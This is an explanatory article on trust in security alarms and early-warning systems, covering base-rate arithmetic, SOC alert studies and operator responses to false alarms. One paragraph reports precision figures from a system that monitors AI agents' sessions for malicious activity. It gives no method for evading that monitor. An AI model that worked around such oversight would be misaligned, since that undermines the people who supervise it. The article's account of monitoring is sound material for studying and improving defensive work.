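# Human Trust and Technical Trust in Automated Security and Early-Warning Systems, and How Such Systems Can Fail Well

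## What trust means for people and for machines

Automated security and early-warning systems monitor computer networks, buildings, airspace or fault lines and raise an alert, or alarm, when something may need a person's attention. An operator receives the alert and decides how to respond. In computer security, the operator is usually an analyst in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks. The analyst first triages alerts, sorting them into those to dismiss, investigate or escalate. An early-warning system combines sensors, software and people to warn of a danger, such as a missile attack or an earthquake, in time to act. In either setting, an alert is useful only if it is correct and the operator believes it, and operators can easily disbelieve a correct alert.

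In *Trust in Man/Machine Security Systems*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2013) describes an incident at the Eisenhower Executive Office Building in Washington. Visitors there wear an electronic badge, active from check-in, and drop it through a slot when they leave. Schneier kept his badge and shielded the slot with his body. The chain made a convincing noise as it fell, and the guard let him through the gate, but the visitor behind him could not get out. Some part of the system had detected a problem but gave the guards no adequate explanation. They assumed that she was the cause because the trouble appeared when she tried to leave. After clearing her, they blamed the system, and a guard eventually had to override something by hand.

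The system was right that a badge was missing. Schneier supposed that the missing badge was soon logged next to his name, and an engineer who read that log might have concluded that the system had worked. The guards had reason to conclude that it hadn't. Schneier argued that people trust a machine a little less each time something goes wrong and the machine communicates it badly. The engineer's confidence is technical trust, which means relying on a component because checkable evidence justifies doing so. The guards lost human trust, which is a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and exposed to harm.

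### Technical trust

*What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of Anderson's widely used textbook, adopts the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition, under which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In Anderson's example, an NSA employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat without authorisation is trusted but not trustworthy.

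A "trusted" component, in this sense, is one that can hurt you, as Gollmann (2006) put it in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*. He recalled that engineers in the 1980s reserved "trustworthy" for components that came with evidence that they would not. The distinction later eroded. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, kept to the old sense of "trusted" when it defined a "root of trust" as a component that must always behave as expected because nobody could detect its misbehaviour. But the same glossary entry also referred to the trustworthiness of the whole platform, so a word for dependence began to sound like a word for safety. Gollmann concluded that security would do better without the term, especially in front of a general audience, who will take "trusted" in its ordinary sense.

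Assurance is the evidence that a trusted component is worth trusting. Anderson's *Security Engineering* defines it as an estimate of the likelihood that a system will not fail in a particular way. The estimate can draw on the process and people behind the system, and on technical records such as failure rates, bug reports, breach reports and insurance claims. The qualification "in a particular way" matters for alarms because a sensor may be very unlikely to crash but quite likely to raise a false alarm, an alert about an event that did not occur. Evidence about crashes does not show how likely false alarms are.

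In *Putting Trust in Security Engineering*, the computer scientist Fred Schneider sorts the grounds for technical trust by where the evidence comes from. An axiomatic basis is faith, for instance in the reputation of the company that sells a product. He rates this as weak evidence because it has nothing to do with the product and is hard to pass from one person to another. An analytic basis comes from testing or from formal verification, in which engineers prove properties of software by logic. Testers cannot try every input, so they have to assume they chose the right ones. A sceptical customer can check a proof with a program far simpler than the one that produced it. A synthesized basis comes from the way engineers combine components, as when they run a service inside an isolated process so that other programs cannot interfere with it.

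None of these removes the need for trust altogether. Isolation protects the service only if the operating system enforces it. If engineers put the operating system inside a virtual machine, they depend instead on the program that runs virtual machines. That program is smaller and easier to understand, but they still have to trust it. Fred Schneider treats every remaining assumption as a potential vulnerability, because an attacker succeeds by making it false. Schneier's badge trick, for example, exploited the guard's assumption that the sound of a chain in the slot meant a badge in the slot.

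Remote attestation is a way of producing such evidence while a system runs. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the scheme for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. When a laptop asks to join a company network, for example, the laptop (the attester) measures its own software and signs the measurements. A verifier compares this evidence with reference values under a stated policy and issues a result. The router that controls admission (the relying party) applies its own policy to the result and admits, restricts or refuses the laptop. The measurements can be layered, so that code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the machine, which then measures the operating system before handing over control. Nothing sits beneath the first layer to measure it, so an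 outside party typically has to vouch for it.

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that system that can inform the choice. Practitioners tend to blur the two terms. An IETF working draft, *Attestation Results* (2026), opens with a 2021 US executive order under which trust in digital infrastructure "should be proportional to how trustworthy and transparent that infrastructure is". Machines can follow this rule, since a router can apply a policy to a signed result every time.

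Attestation can show that a detector runs the approved software in the approved configuration, but that software may still raise mostly false alarms. Measured error rates are a better guide to whether an alarm is likely to be real, provided they were measured under the conditions in which the operator works. Certificates can also fail to account for how a product is used. Anderson notes that "system" can mean anything from a single chip to a product together with its staff, managers and customers. Vendors and evaluators tend to concentrate on the technical components, and businesses on the people. He knew of many products that were certified because their hardware was secure but failed badly when they ran a particular application or when people used them in ways the designers had not expected.

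Flechais, Riegelsberger and Sasse (2005), in *Divide and Conquer*, discussed the role of trust and assurance in the design of secure socio-technical systems, which are made up of people as well as machines. Trust differs from assurance if trust in the everyday sense involves uncertainty. Someone who relies on a component because it has passed tests is relying on the tests, and the more the tests establish, the less that person has to take on trust. Fred Schneider's 2007 draft textbook, *Schneider on Security*, defines a trustworthy system as one that does what its users expect and nothing else, and that comes with a compelling basis for believing so. Operators seldom see that basis. Gollmann observed that users come to trust complex technologies through experience, not because they understand them.

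### Human trust

The most useful account of operators' trust comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed definitions from several disciplines and found that researchers had used "trust" to mean a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. The paper defines trust as an attitude. In its model, beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action, called reliance, if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated aid and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A log of which alerts an analyst acted on is therefore an imperfect record of what the analyst trusts.

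Some sociologists deny that people can trust a machine. De Paoli and Kerr (2008), in *Conceptualising Trust*, report the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's view that people who say they trust Swiss watches really trust the designers, producers and operators behind them. Lee and See argue that people can trust machines, because people respond socially to technology and experimenters can measure trust in automation consistently. The two views are closer than they seem, because Lee and See also count the makers' reasons for building a system as a basis of trust. Their three bases are performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it).

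Performance is the system's record of reliability, predictability and ability to do the task at hand. Process concerns whether the system's methods suit the situation, which an operator can judge only if the methods are understandable. Purpose concerns what the designers meant the system to do and whether it is now doing that kind of work. Purpose is the closest of these bases to Sztompka's point because it depends on the designer having communicated an intention to the operator. The model's strength is that the bases support one another.

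Trust tends to survive errors better when it rests on more than one basis. An analyst who knows only that a detection rule has usually been right has little other reason to trust it when it is wrong. The guards at the Washington gate also had only performance to go on. An analyst who also knows what the rule looks for can see why it misfired and judge whether the fault will recur.

How much a person trusts a system matters less than whether that trust is appropriate, which Lee and See describe in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely trust matches the system's capability. A person overtrusts a system when their trust exceeds what it can do, and distrusts it when their trust falls short. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. An analyst who trusts an excellent detector and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution,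 even if that level of trust is right for one of them.

When trust has high functional specificity, an operator trusts each part or mode of a system according to its own merits. When it has high temporal specificity, the operator's trust changes with the system's capability from moment to moment. A system's design can make either harder to achieve. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) considers an air traffic control system in which false warnings of aircraft conflicts are frequent and use the same sound as other alarms, and suggests that controllers might come to disregard the system's alerts. A controller who cannot tell the alarms apart will find it hard to distrust only the unreliable one.

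People also differ in how they come to trust, and a readiness to trust is not gullibility. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that measured how well people detected automation failures. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say this needs further study.

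*Trust equals less death* (Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, 2024) reports interviews with ten people who work with automated systems in British defence and security. Less senior staff, mostly in land forces, tended to describe trust as handing over control completely. Pilots tended to trust a system only as far as they could control it themselves, while technical and intelligence staff preferred to keep evaluating it as they worked. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these attitudes are, but they suggest that trust depends on a person's rank and training as well as on the machine's record. One interviewee remarked that a person can distrust a system and still acknowledge that it is trustworthy.

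### When trust and soundness part

Poorly fitted trust leads to two kinds of error, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, named misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation. It can lead people to monitor a machine too little or to make biased decisions. In automation bias, for example, people tend to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it or miss what it does not flag. In Lee and See's example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is neglecting or rejecting automation that could have helped, and Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause.

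An operator may trust or distrust a system, whether or not the system is sound. In June 2023, when attackers linked to China broke into email accounts hosted by Microsoft, the US State Department had a sound detector and trusted it. CIO Dive, summarising the Cyber Safety Review Board's official inquiry, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), reported that the department learned of the attack before Microsoft did because it had written its own detection rule, "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used a detailed log for which Microsoft charged extra at the time. The department's security operations centre followed up the alert, and IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says* (2024) reports that it warned Microsoft on 16 June. The alert was probably easier to believe because the department had written the rule itself,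 and so knew how it worked and what it was for as well as its record. Microsoft's email service was also trusted, in Anderson's sense, and its failure exposed the department's mail.

Distrust of a sound system leads to disuse. Lee and See cite paper mills in which some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Disuse attracts less attention than accidents such as shipwrecks, perhaps because nothing dramatic happens.

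One evening at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, illustrates both combinations in which the machine is wrong. On 20 October 2025, gun-detection software from Omnilert flagged a student who was holding a bag of Doritos. According to The Baltimore Banner's timeline, the alert went out for review at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff correctly judged it false and cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal reported the same alert to a police officer assigned to the school. Police came, and the student, who was unarmed, later described having a gun pointed at him, in a report that KRDO carried.

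One bad image does not show that the software is generally unsound, but the Banner also reported that the district had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Reviewers who doubt such a system are showing calibrated trust, which means their trust matches what the system can do. Their doubt is not "distrust" in Lee and See's sense, which refers to a mistaken lack of trust.

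### The person's place in the loop

The Kenwood reviewers were humans in the loop, meaning the system cannot act until a person decides. According to the school system's account in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*, trained staff validate or cancel each alert and notify the police only if they validate it. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone positioned to stop it. In a SOC, software that detects possible malicious code on a laptop might need an analyst's approval before disconnecting the laptop, disconnect it while an analyst watches, or disconnect it with no one watching. An earthquake warning may leave only seconds, too few for a person to approve each action.

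A person in the loop is a safeguard only if no one can act without that person's approval. At Kenwood, the reviewers made the correct decision, but the principal's call to the officer bypassed them and the response went ahead. Other administrators also received the alerts and cancellations for awareness. The Banner counted fifteen recipients of the notification, ten of them in the police department.

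Detectors make mistakes and people sometimes ignore reviewers' warnings, so designers also have to decide what should happen when a system is wrong. A system fails well when its failure is visible, contained and recoverable, so that little harm follows. Part of designing for this is choosing whether a check that stops working lets everything through (failing open) or blocks everything (failing closed). Schneier's first requirement was visibility. The ways a system can fail, and what each failure looks like, must be defined for both the people and the machine, and the machine must alert people when an expected step does not happen. He accepted that the extra error handling and internal checking would make the machine more complicated, but asked that its messages to the guard be simple. At the gate in Washington, a message that the previous visitor's badge had not reached the slot would have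 been enough.

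## Why accurate detectors still produce mostly false alarms

Fewer than 1% of the gun alerts in Baltimore County required a call to the police. Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can have a record like that, because the share of alerts that are real depends on how rare the threat is as well as on the detector's accuracy. The 1% figure alone therefore doesn't show whether the county's software is accurate.

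### From event to alert

A detector measures each event, such as a login, a network connection or an entry in a system's log. It converts this measurement, called the signal, into a score for how suspicious the event is. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alert.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two families of detector. Anomaly detectors flag behaviour that is unusual for a user or a machine. Some of the tools the paper discusses gave rarer behaviour a higher score, and the operator chose the score at which the alarm would sound. Signature detectors compare events with descriptions of known attacks, and an event either matches or it doesn't. They also have a threshold, in effect, because whoever writes a signature can make it broad, to catch more variations of an attack, or narrow, to avoid flagging harmless behaviour.

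A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alert, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that raise one. Engineers can measure both in a laboratory by running the detector on known attacks and known harmless activity. The base rate is the share of all monitored events that are real threats, and it depends on where the detector is used. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real threat. This is what the operator experiences, and it depends on the other three quantities.

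Call the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*. Out of *N* events, *bN* are attacks, and *d* × *bN* of those raise alerts. The other (1 − *b*)*N* events are harmless, and *f* × (1 − *b*)*N* of those raise alerts as well. Precision is the first group of alerts divided by both groups together, and *N* cancels:

precision = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alert given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alert.

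If a network has 1,000,000 events a day, 20 of which are attacks, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate will catch an average of 19.8 attacks a day. It will also raise false alarms on 1% of the 999,980 harmless events, or about 10,000 a day. Only about 0.2% of the roughly 10,020 daily alerts will be real. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours a day and require more than 200 people on eight-hour shifts.

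A better detection rate would hardly help, since a detector that caught all 20 attacks would still raise 10,000 false alarms. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.002%, or one in 50,000 harmless events, for half the alerts to be real. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because this detector classifies about 99% of events correctly, while one that never raised an alert would classify 99.998% correctly.

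The alerts are still informative. An alert raises the chance that a given event is an attack from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 500. This roughly 99-fold increase is strong evidence, but far from enough to make an attack likely.

### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson introduced the problem using the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess much higher because they neglect how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

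He then imagined a small computer installation with a few dozen workstations, a few servers and about two dozen users, producing 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, as in the example above. One security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of 66%. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision is 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2% at best.

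That last case comes to about 100 false alarms a day, because Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. He had set 100 a day as a ceiling on the workload. He argued that a system could meet this ceiling and still be useless, because he expected the officer to stop caring about alarms that were wrong 98 times in 100. He admitted that no experiments on computer security supported this expectation and relied instead on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He concluded that the limiting factor for an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms, and that engineers should judge this ability against the number of intrusions they expect to detect.

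The same arithmetic makes the absence of an alarm look very reliable. In Axelsson's scenario, an event that raises no alarm is almost certainly harmless, even if the detector catches nothing, because nearly all events are harmless.

Axelsson compared his requirement with the published tests he could find. The anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some other systems came close to meeting it, including the best signature detector in an evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA. He doubted how far these results would carry over to real networks, because the DARPA traffic was simulated and the detectors did much worse on attacks that were new to them. He also called his own base rate subjective, and wrote that proving detectors could not meet the standard would take as much further work as proving they could.

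The argument also depends on what counts as an event, which Axelsson raised as an open problem. Suppose a detector classified whole machines once a day instead of single records, and two machines out of 50 were under attack. The base rate would be 4%, and a detector with the same 99% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 80%. However, the operator would get no warning until the end of the day. Those rates may also be harder to reach, because a single harmless oddity during the day can make a machine look suspicious.

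### Where to set the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss more attacks. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the detection rate at each false-alarm rate. The curve runs from 0% for both rates, where nothing raises an alert, to 100% for both, where everything does. A useful detector's curve rises steeply between those points.

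The table below continues the example of 1,000,000 events. It assumes that the scores of harmless events and attacks follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the original 99% and 1%. Real scores rarely fit such curves this neatly, but the pattern is typical.

| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught, of 20 | False alarms a day | Precision | Hours of work a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 1,670 |
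| 0.1% | 18.8 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 170 |
| 0.01% | 16.5 | 100 | 14% | 19 |
| 0.001% | 13.0 | 10 | 57% | 4 |

Moving from the first row to the second means missing one more attack a day but saves 1,500 hours of work. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack does and who pays for the hours. Vendors and operators are likely to judge this differently. A missed attack embarrasses the vendor, because customers can compare products by what they catch, while the operator pays for the time spent on false alarms. The vendor also writes for many networks at once and can't know what is normal on each.

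*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) examined the rules of a commercial security operations centre (SOC) that monitors other organisations' networks. The SOC wrote some of its rules and acquired others from public and commercial sources. It switched off rules whose false positives outweighed what they might detect. Rules that matched a general characteristic of an attack, which designers believe catch more variants, caused significantly more unnecessary work. Most of the acquired rules probably matched a proxy for malicious behaviour, and most lacked exceptions and any limit on repeated alerts. The paper also cites earlier interviews in which SOCs seldom had a routine way to report false positives back to rule writers, who may therefore not learn how much unnecessary work their choices cause.

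### What the alerts at one centre were

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses real alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whereas Axelsson had to assume his numbers. A nine-person SOC there looks after thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. The researchers collected 115.6 million alerts that one network-monitoring tool, Zeek, raised between April 2018 and July 2022. They also obtained forensic reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002, 11 of which happened while the alerts were being recorded. With guidance from the centre's analysts, they matched alerts to attacks by searching for alerts from the day of the attack that involved the attacker's or the victim's network address.

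The analysis of what caused the alerts covers only the 14.4 million from December 2020 onwards, when the centre had an automatic system for blocking suspicious addresses. It linked 1,114 of these alerts, or 0.01%, to successful attacks and 27% to failed attempts, mostly scans of the network for weak points. Another 49% were classed as benign triggers, alerts that correctly report an event which turns out to be legitimate or accepted by the organisation. The remaining 24% were unexplained.

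The 0.01% comes from three attacks, and one of them produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. In November 2021 an intruder used an account without a password to get into a database server, then scanned and probed other machines from it. The first alert came at 3:44 a.m., two minutes after the break-in, and an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 7:11. Without that incident, the share would be 13 alerts in 14.4 million, or about one in a million. Because alerts come in bursts, the share of alerts tied to attacks is a poor measure of how many attacks there were.

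The 0.01% figure is the share of alerts that corresponded to successful attacks, so it measures precision. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a research survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), cites it as Axelsson's base-rate problem in practice, but a base rate would be a share of events, not alerts. The figure is also a strict measure of precision because it excludes failed attacks. If those also count as real threats, precision at the centre was at least 27%. Calculating a false-alarm rate from either figure would require knowing how many events Zeek examined.

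The study covers one centre, which deliberately opens part of its network to researchers elsewhere, so both malicious and legitimate connections can come from anywhere. It leaves out alerts from other tools, including those that run on individual machines, and the unexplained quarter may include attacks that the SOC missed. Four of the 11 known attacks raised no relevant Zeek alert, and the centre learned of them from users or through other channels. In at least three of those four, the intruder had taken over a legitimate user's account. A lower threshold might not have caught them, because their network traffic looked much like ordinary use.

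Data from Teuwen and colleagues show a similar imbalance at a different kind of SOC. Two of its customers, a large educational institution and a smaller IT company, produced about 30 million alerts in 390 days, and the SOC reported 42 incidents. That is about one incident for every 700,000 alerts, but this ratio overstates the burden on the analysts because the researchers put back rules that the SOC normally suppresses, and because the SOC reports an incident only if at least one step of an attack succeeded. A minority of the rules raised most of the alerts, and the vast majority of the rules never fired.

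### False alarms and benign triggers

Operators often call any alert that needs no action a false positive, but these alerts are of two kinds. A false alarm reports something that did not happen. A benign trigger correctly reports something that needs no response, such as a weak encryption key on a machine that the SOC is about to retire. Interviews with 20 SOC members had suggested that most so-called false positives were benign triggers, and Yang and colleagues wanted to test this quantitatively.

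They found 7.06 million benign triggers. About 2.7 million came from security firms the centre had hired to test its defences, and most of these concerned Log4j, a serious software flaw disclosed in late 2021. Another 1.4 million arose because partner organisations hosted websites on the centre's machines, and this activity resembles that of a machine an intruder has taken over. More than 2.5 million were notices that logging had failed. These are hardly security alerts, so the 49% partly reflects the centre's habit of sending routine notices through the same channel. The researchers did not count strict false alarms separately, and some are probably among the alerts they could not explain.

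False alarms and benign triggers have different remedies. Engineers can fix a false alarm by correcting the rule or improving the detector. With a benign trigger the detector was right, and a more accurate one would raise the same alert. Raising the threshold may even make matters worse, because a good test of a network's defences looks like an attack and should score highly. The SOC needs information about its own organisation, such as which scanners it runs and which old machines it has decided to tolerate. Failed attempts need a third remedy. The centre's router could block many of them automatically, and automatic handling dealt with 45% of all alerts. That still left 13,764 alerts a day, which at ten minutes each would give nine people almost 2,300 hours of work a day to share.

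Two analysts helped the researchers compile the lists of legitimate activity, largely by hand. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the blocking system. Lists of exceptions are also risky, because an intruder who takes over an exempt machine can act without raising the alert. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

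*ADR* (2026) reports the categories separately for a system that one company deployed to monitor AI agents. Analysts judged 34% of the sessions that reached them to be true positives, 17% to be true but not malicious, and 49% to be false positives. The true but non-malicious sessions came mainly from the company's own teams of authorised attackers. Many of the false positives were complicated but harmless work, such as analysing a large body of code, that was escalated out of caution. Precision was far higher than in Illinois, but earlier stages of the system had already selected the sessions that analysts saw.

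### Whether practitioners see a problem

The interviews in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) seem to contradict this. Of the 18 SOC analysts and managers interviewed, 15 said false positives were not a major issue for their systems. Only one of the eight analysts and two of the ten managers called a high false-positive rate a problem. The paper presents this as a challenge to academics, who tend to regard false positives as fatal to automatic detection.

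The sample is small, and the researchers recruited most participants through their own contacts or referrals, but the result is believable. All the participants tuned their systems, correcting each false positive as they found it, so the alerts they described had already been through a good deal of filtering. In the interviews, a false positive meant legitimate activity that a system classifies as malicious, and an analyst who expects the company's own scanner to set off an alert may not think of that alert as an error. Five participants did complain that outside threat feeds flooded them with uncorrelated or irrelevant data.

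Tuning also replaces some false alarms with missed attacks. One manager called false positives "always a balancing act" and said that he could eliminate all of them, but would then miss some real attacks. A SOC that has moved down a few rows in the table above will have few complaints about false alarms, but it will miss more attacks, which the analysts may never hear about. Kokulu and colleagues' finding therefore counts against the claim that detector errors overwhelm most analysts, but it doesn't show that SOCs have overcome the base-rate problem.

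### Filtering the alerts again

Since no single threshold works well when attacks are so rare, many SOCs add a second stage that sorts the alerts. In risk-based alerting, a SOC scores alerts by how they combine. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic might each be harmless, but on one computer in one day they suggest malware. Combining signs can greatly reduce false alarms if the signs are independent. If two independent detectors each had the 99% and 1% rates from the example, and the SOC looked only at events that both flagged, it would have about 120 alerts a day, 16% of them real. In practice, the signs often share a cause, such as a software update, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence of an attack.

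Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested risk-based alerting on eight sets of alerts from one company's network and four test environments. At the company, six rules in a single tool had raised 15,060 alerts in a week. They ranked alerts by severity and by whether they were numerous, varied, rare or irregular. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the combined ranking averaged 0.92 at placing real alerts above false ones, against 0.72 for severity alone. This measure does not depend on how rare attacks are, so a ranking can score well and still have mostly false alerts near the top. Some SOCs have reported large gains from the method, including a rise in the true-positive rate from 7% to 33%, but these are practitioners' own before-and-after figures.

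AI systems can also do the second sorting. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small subset had evidence from live operations. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent that investigates alerts recognised 97.1% of 475 real cases and wrongly passed on 85 of 319 false ones. Real cases made up 60% of that test, so about 84% of the cases it passed on were real. If it made errors at the same rates on the worked example's 10,020 daily alerts, it would pass on about 2,680, and fewer than 1% would be real.

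## How operators respond to unreliable alarms

Axelsson predicted that a security officer would stop caring about constant false alarms. Experiments on alarms outside computer security, which go back at least to the 1980s, partly support this. People respond less to alarms that are usually false, but often for good reasons, and they can also be too ready to believe a machine.

### The cry-wolf effect

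In the cry-wolf effect, people respond more slowly to alarms, or stop responding, after repeated false ones. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in *Cry Wolf* (1984) by threatening volunteers with an electric shock, calling it off, and measuring how they reacted when the threat returned. In one series, three warnings led up to the shock, and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz measured fear separately from protective behaviour, because people who have become less afraid may still take precautions. He suspected that the timing of the decision to protect themselves explained how the two were related, so in his next experiment he used the instructions to change when volunteers had to decide.

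Alarms in a control room compete with other work, so a threatened shock is a poor model of them. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes a more realistic experiment, in which alarms interrupted 138 undergraduates during a demanding coordination task. Of these alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so followed an all-or-none strategy.

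### What matching costs

Matching, or responding to alarms at the rate at which they are true, is usually a mistake. Suppose an operator cannot tell one alarm from another, and a share *p* of them are true. Let *M* be the loss from a missed threat and *F* the loss from a needless response. The average loss is *pM* from ignoring an alarm and (1 − *p*)*F* from responding, so responding is better whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). Since *p* is the same for every alarm, whichever choice is better for one is better for all of them.

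The table below applies this to 100 alarms, 25 of them true. An operator who matches their response rate to the share of true alarms responds to 25 alarms at random. On average, 18.75 of those responses are to false alarms, and 18.75 of the 75 ignored alarms are true.

| Policy | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to all | 75 | 75 |
| Ignore all | 25 | 500 |
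| Match (respond to 25) | 37.5 | 394 |

Matching is never the best policy here. If a miss and a needless response are equally bad, the operator should ignore every alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the operator should respond to every alarm that has more than about a 5% chance of being true. If the operator has time for only 25 responses, it would be better to choose the 25 most suspicious alarms than to pick at random.

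In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found that matching may be less common than averages suggest. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They calculated and ordered supplies while an alarm system checked about six containers of finished product a minute. A green light indicated a sound container and a red light, the alarm, a faulty one. Students could let the container pass or send it for rework, but they couldn't check it. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so responding to alarms gained points on average only if more than half of them were true.

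Manzey and colleagues gave five groups of students alarms with a precision of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% by changing how many containers were faulty. In every group, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of sound ones. The students practised on 100 containers, with feedback, and then saw the system's actual figures, so if they tended to ignore alarms, it was unlikely to be because they misjudged the alarms' accuracy.

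When precision was 50% or lower, average response rates looked almost exactly like probability matching. But of the 35 students in those three groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. Most of those with mixed strategies responded more often than matching would predict. Where half the alarms were true, for example, they responded to 66%. In the two groups with higher precision, 16 of the 21 students responded to almost every alarm.

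Ignoring the alarms earned the most points when fewer than half were true, and it left more time for ordering supplies. Some of the cry-wolf effect was therefore a sensible response to the scoring. In a real plant, ignoring alarms would have been a bad policy if a faulty batch cost far more than needless rework. The students with mixed strategies scored lower, and Manzey and colleagues suggested that these students were reluctant to ignore an alarm. That reluctance may be useful in computer security, where a missed intrusion can be very expensive.

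### Compliance and reliance

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when the system alerts, from reliance, which is staying at ease when it is silent. Ignoring alarms is a failure of compliance, but operators can also lose reliance. Meyer reasoned that compliance should depend on how often alarms are true, and reliance on how often nothing is wrong when the system is silent. False alarms should then reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

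Under Meyer's distinction, misses should make pilots look at the gauges more often, and false alarms should make them slower to act on an alert. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports that the evidence tended to support this. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, tested the distinction by recording where people looked while they flew a simulated drone. One group had no aid for monitoring the drone's systems, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. The results were consistent with Meyer's distinction.

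However, the two responses are not fully independent. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007), people did a tracking task while an aid helped them monitor a system. An aid prone to misses reduced only reliance, but an aid prone to false alarms reduced both and did more harm to overall performance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, also found that false alarms affected reliance, while misses left compliance largely unchanged. A possible explanation is that people who stop believing an alarm start watching the raw data, and so no longer rely on the alarm's silence either.

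The chemical plant experiment seems to contradict this. In the three groups where a green light was most often right, students accepted nearly all green lights, however many false alarms they had seen. But Manzey and colleagues varied precision by changing how many containers were faulty, so the groups with the most false alarms also had the most trustworthy green lights. If false alarms did make students rely less on green lights, this could have hidden some of the effect, and the researchers acknowledged that they hadn't designed the experiment to detect such effects.

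Misses seem to have little effect on compliance, while false alarms can damage both compliance and reliance. SOCs probably have more trouble with compliance than with reliance, because their analysts see false alarms all day and may never hear about a miss. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the many false alarms in safety-related workplaces to a "fail-safe approach", in which designers set thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible.

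### Whether an unreliable aid is worse than none

False alarms might do enough damage that operators would be better off without the aid. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies to estimate how an aid's benefit depends on its reliability. The benefit fell to zero at about 70% reliability, and below that people tended to do worse with an aid than without one. Reliability mattered more when workload was high, perhaps because busy people had less time to notice the aid's mistakes.

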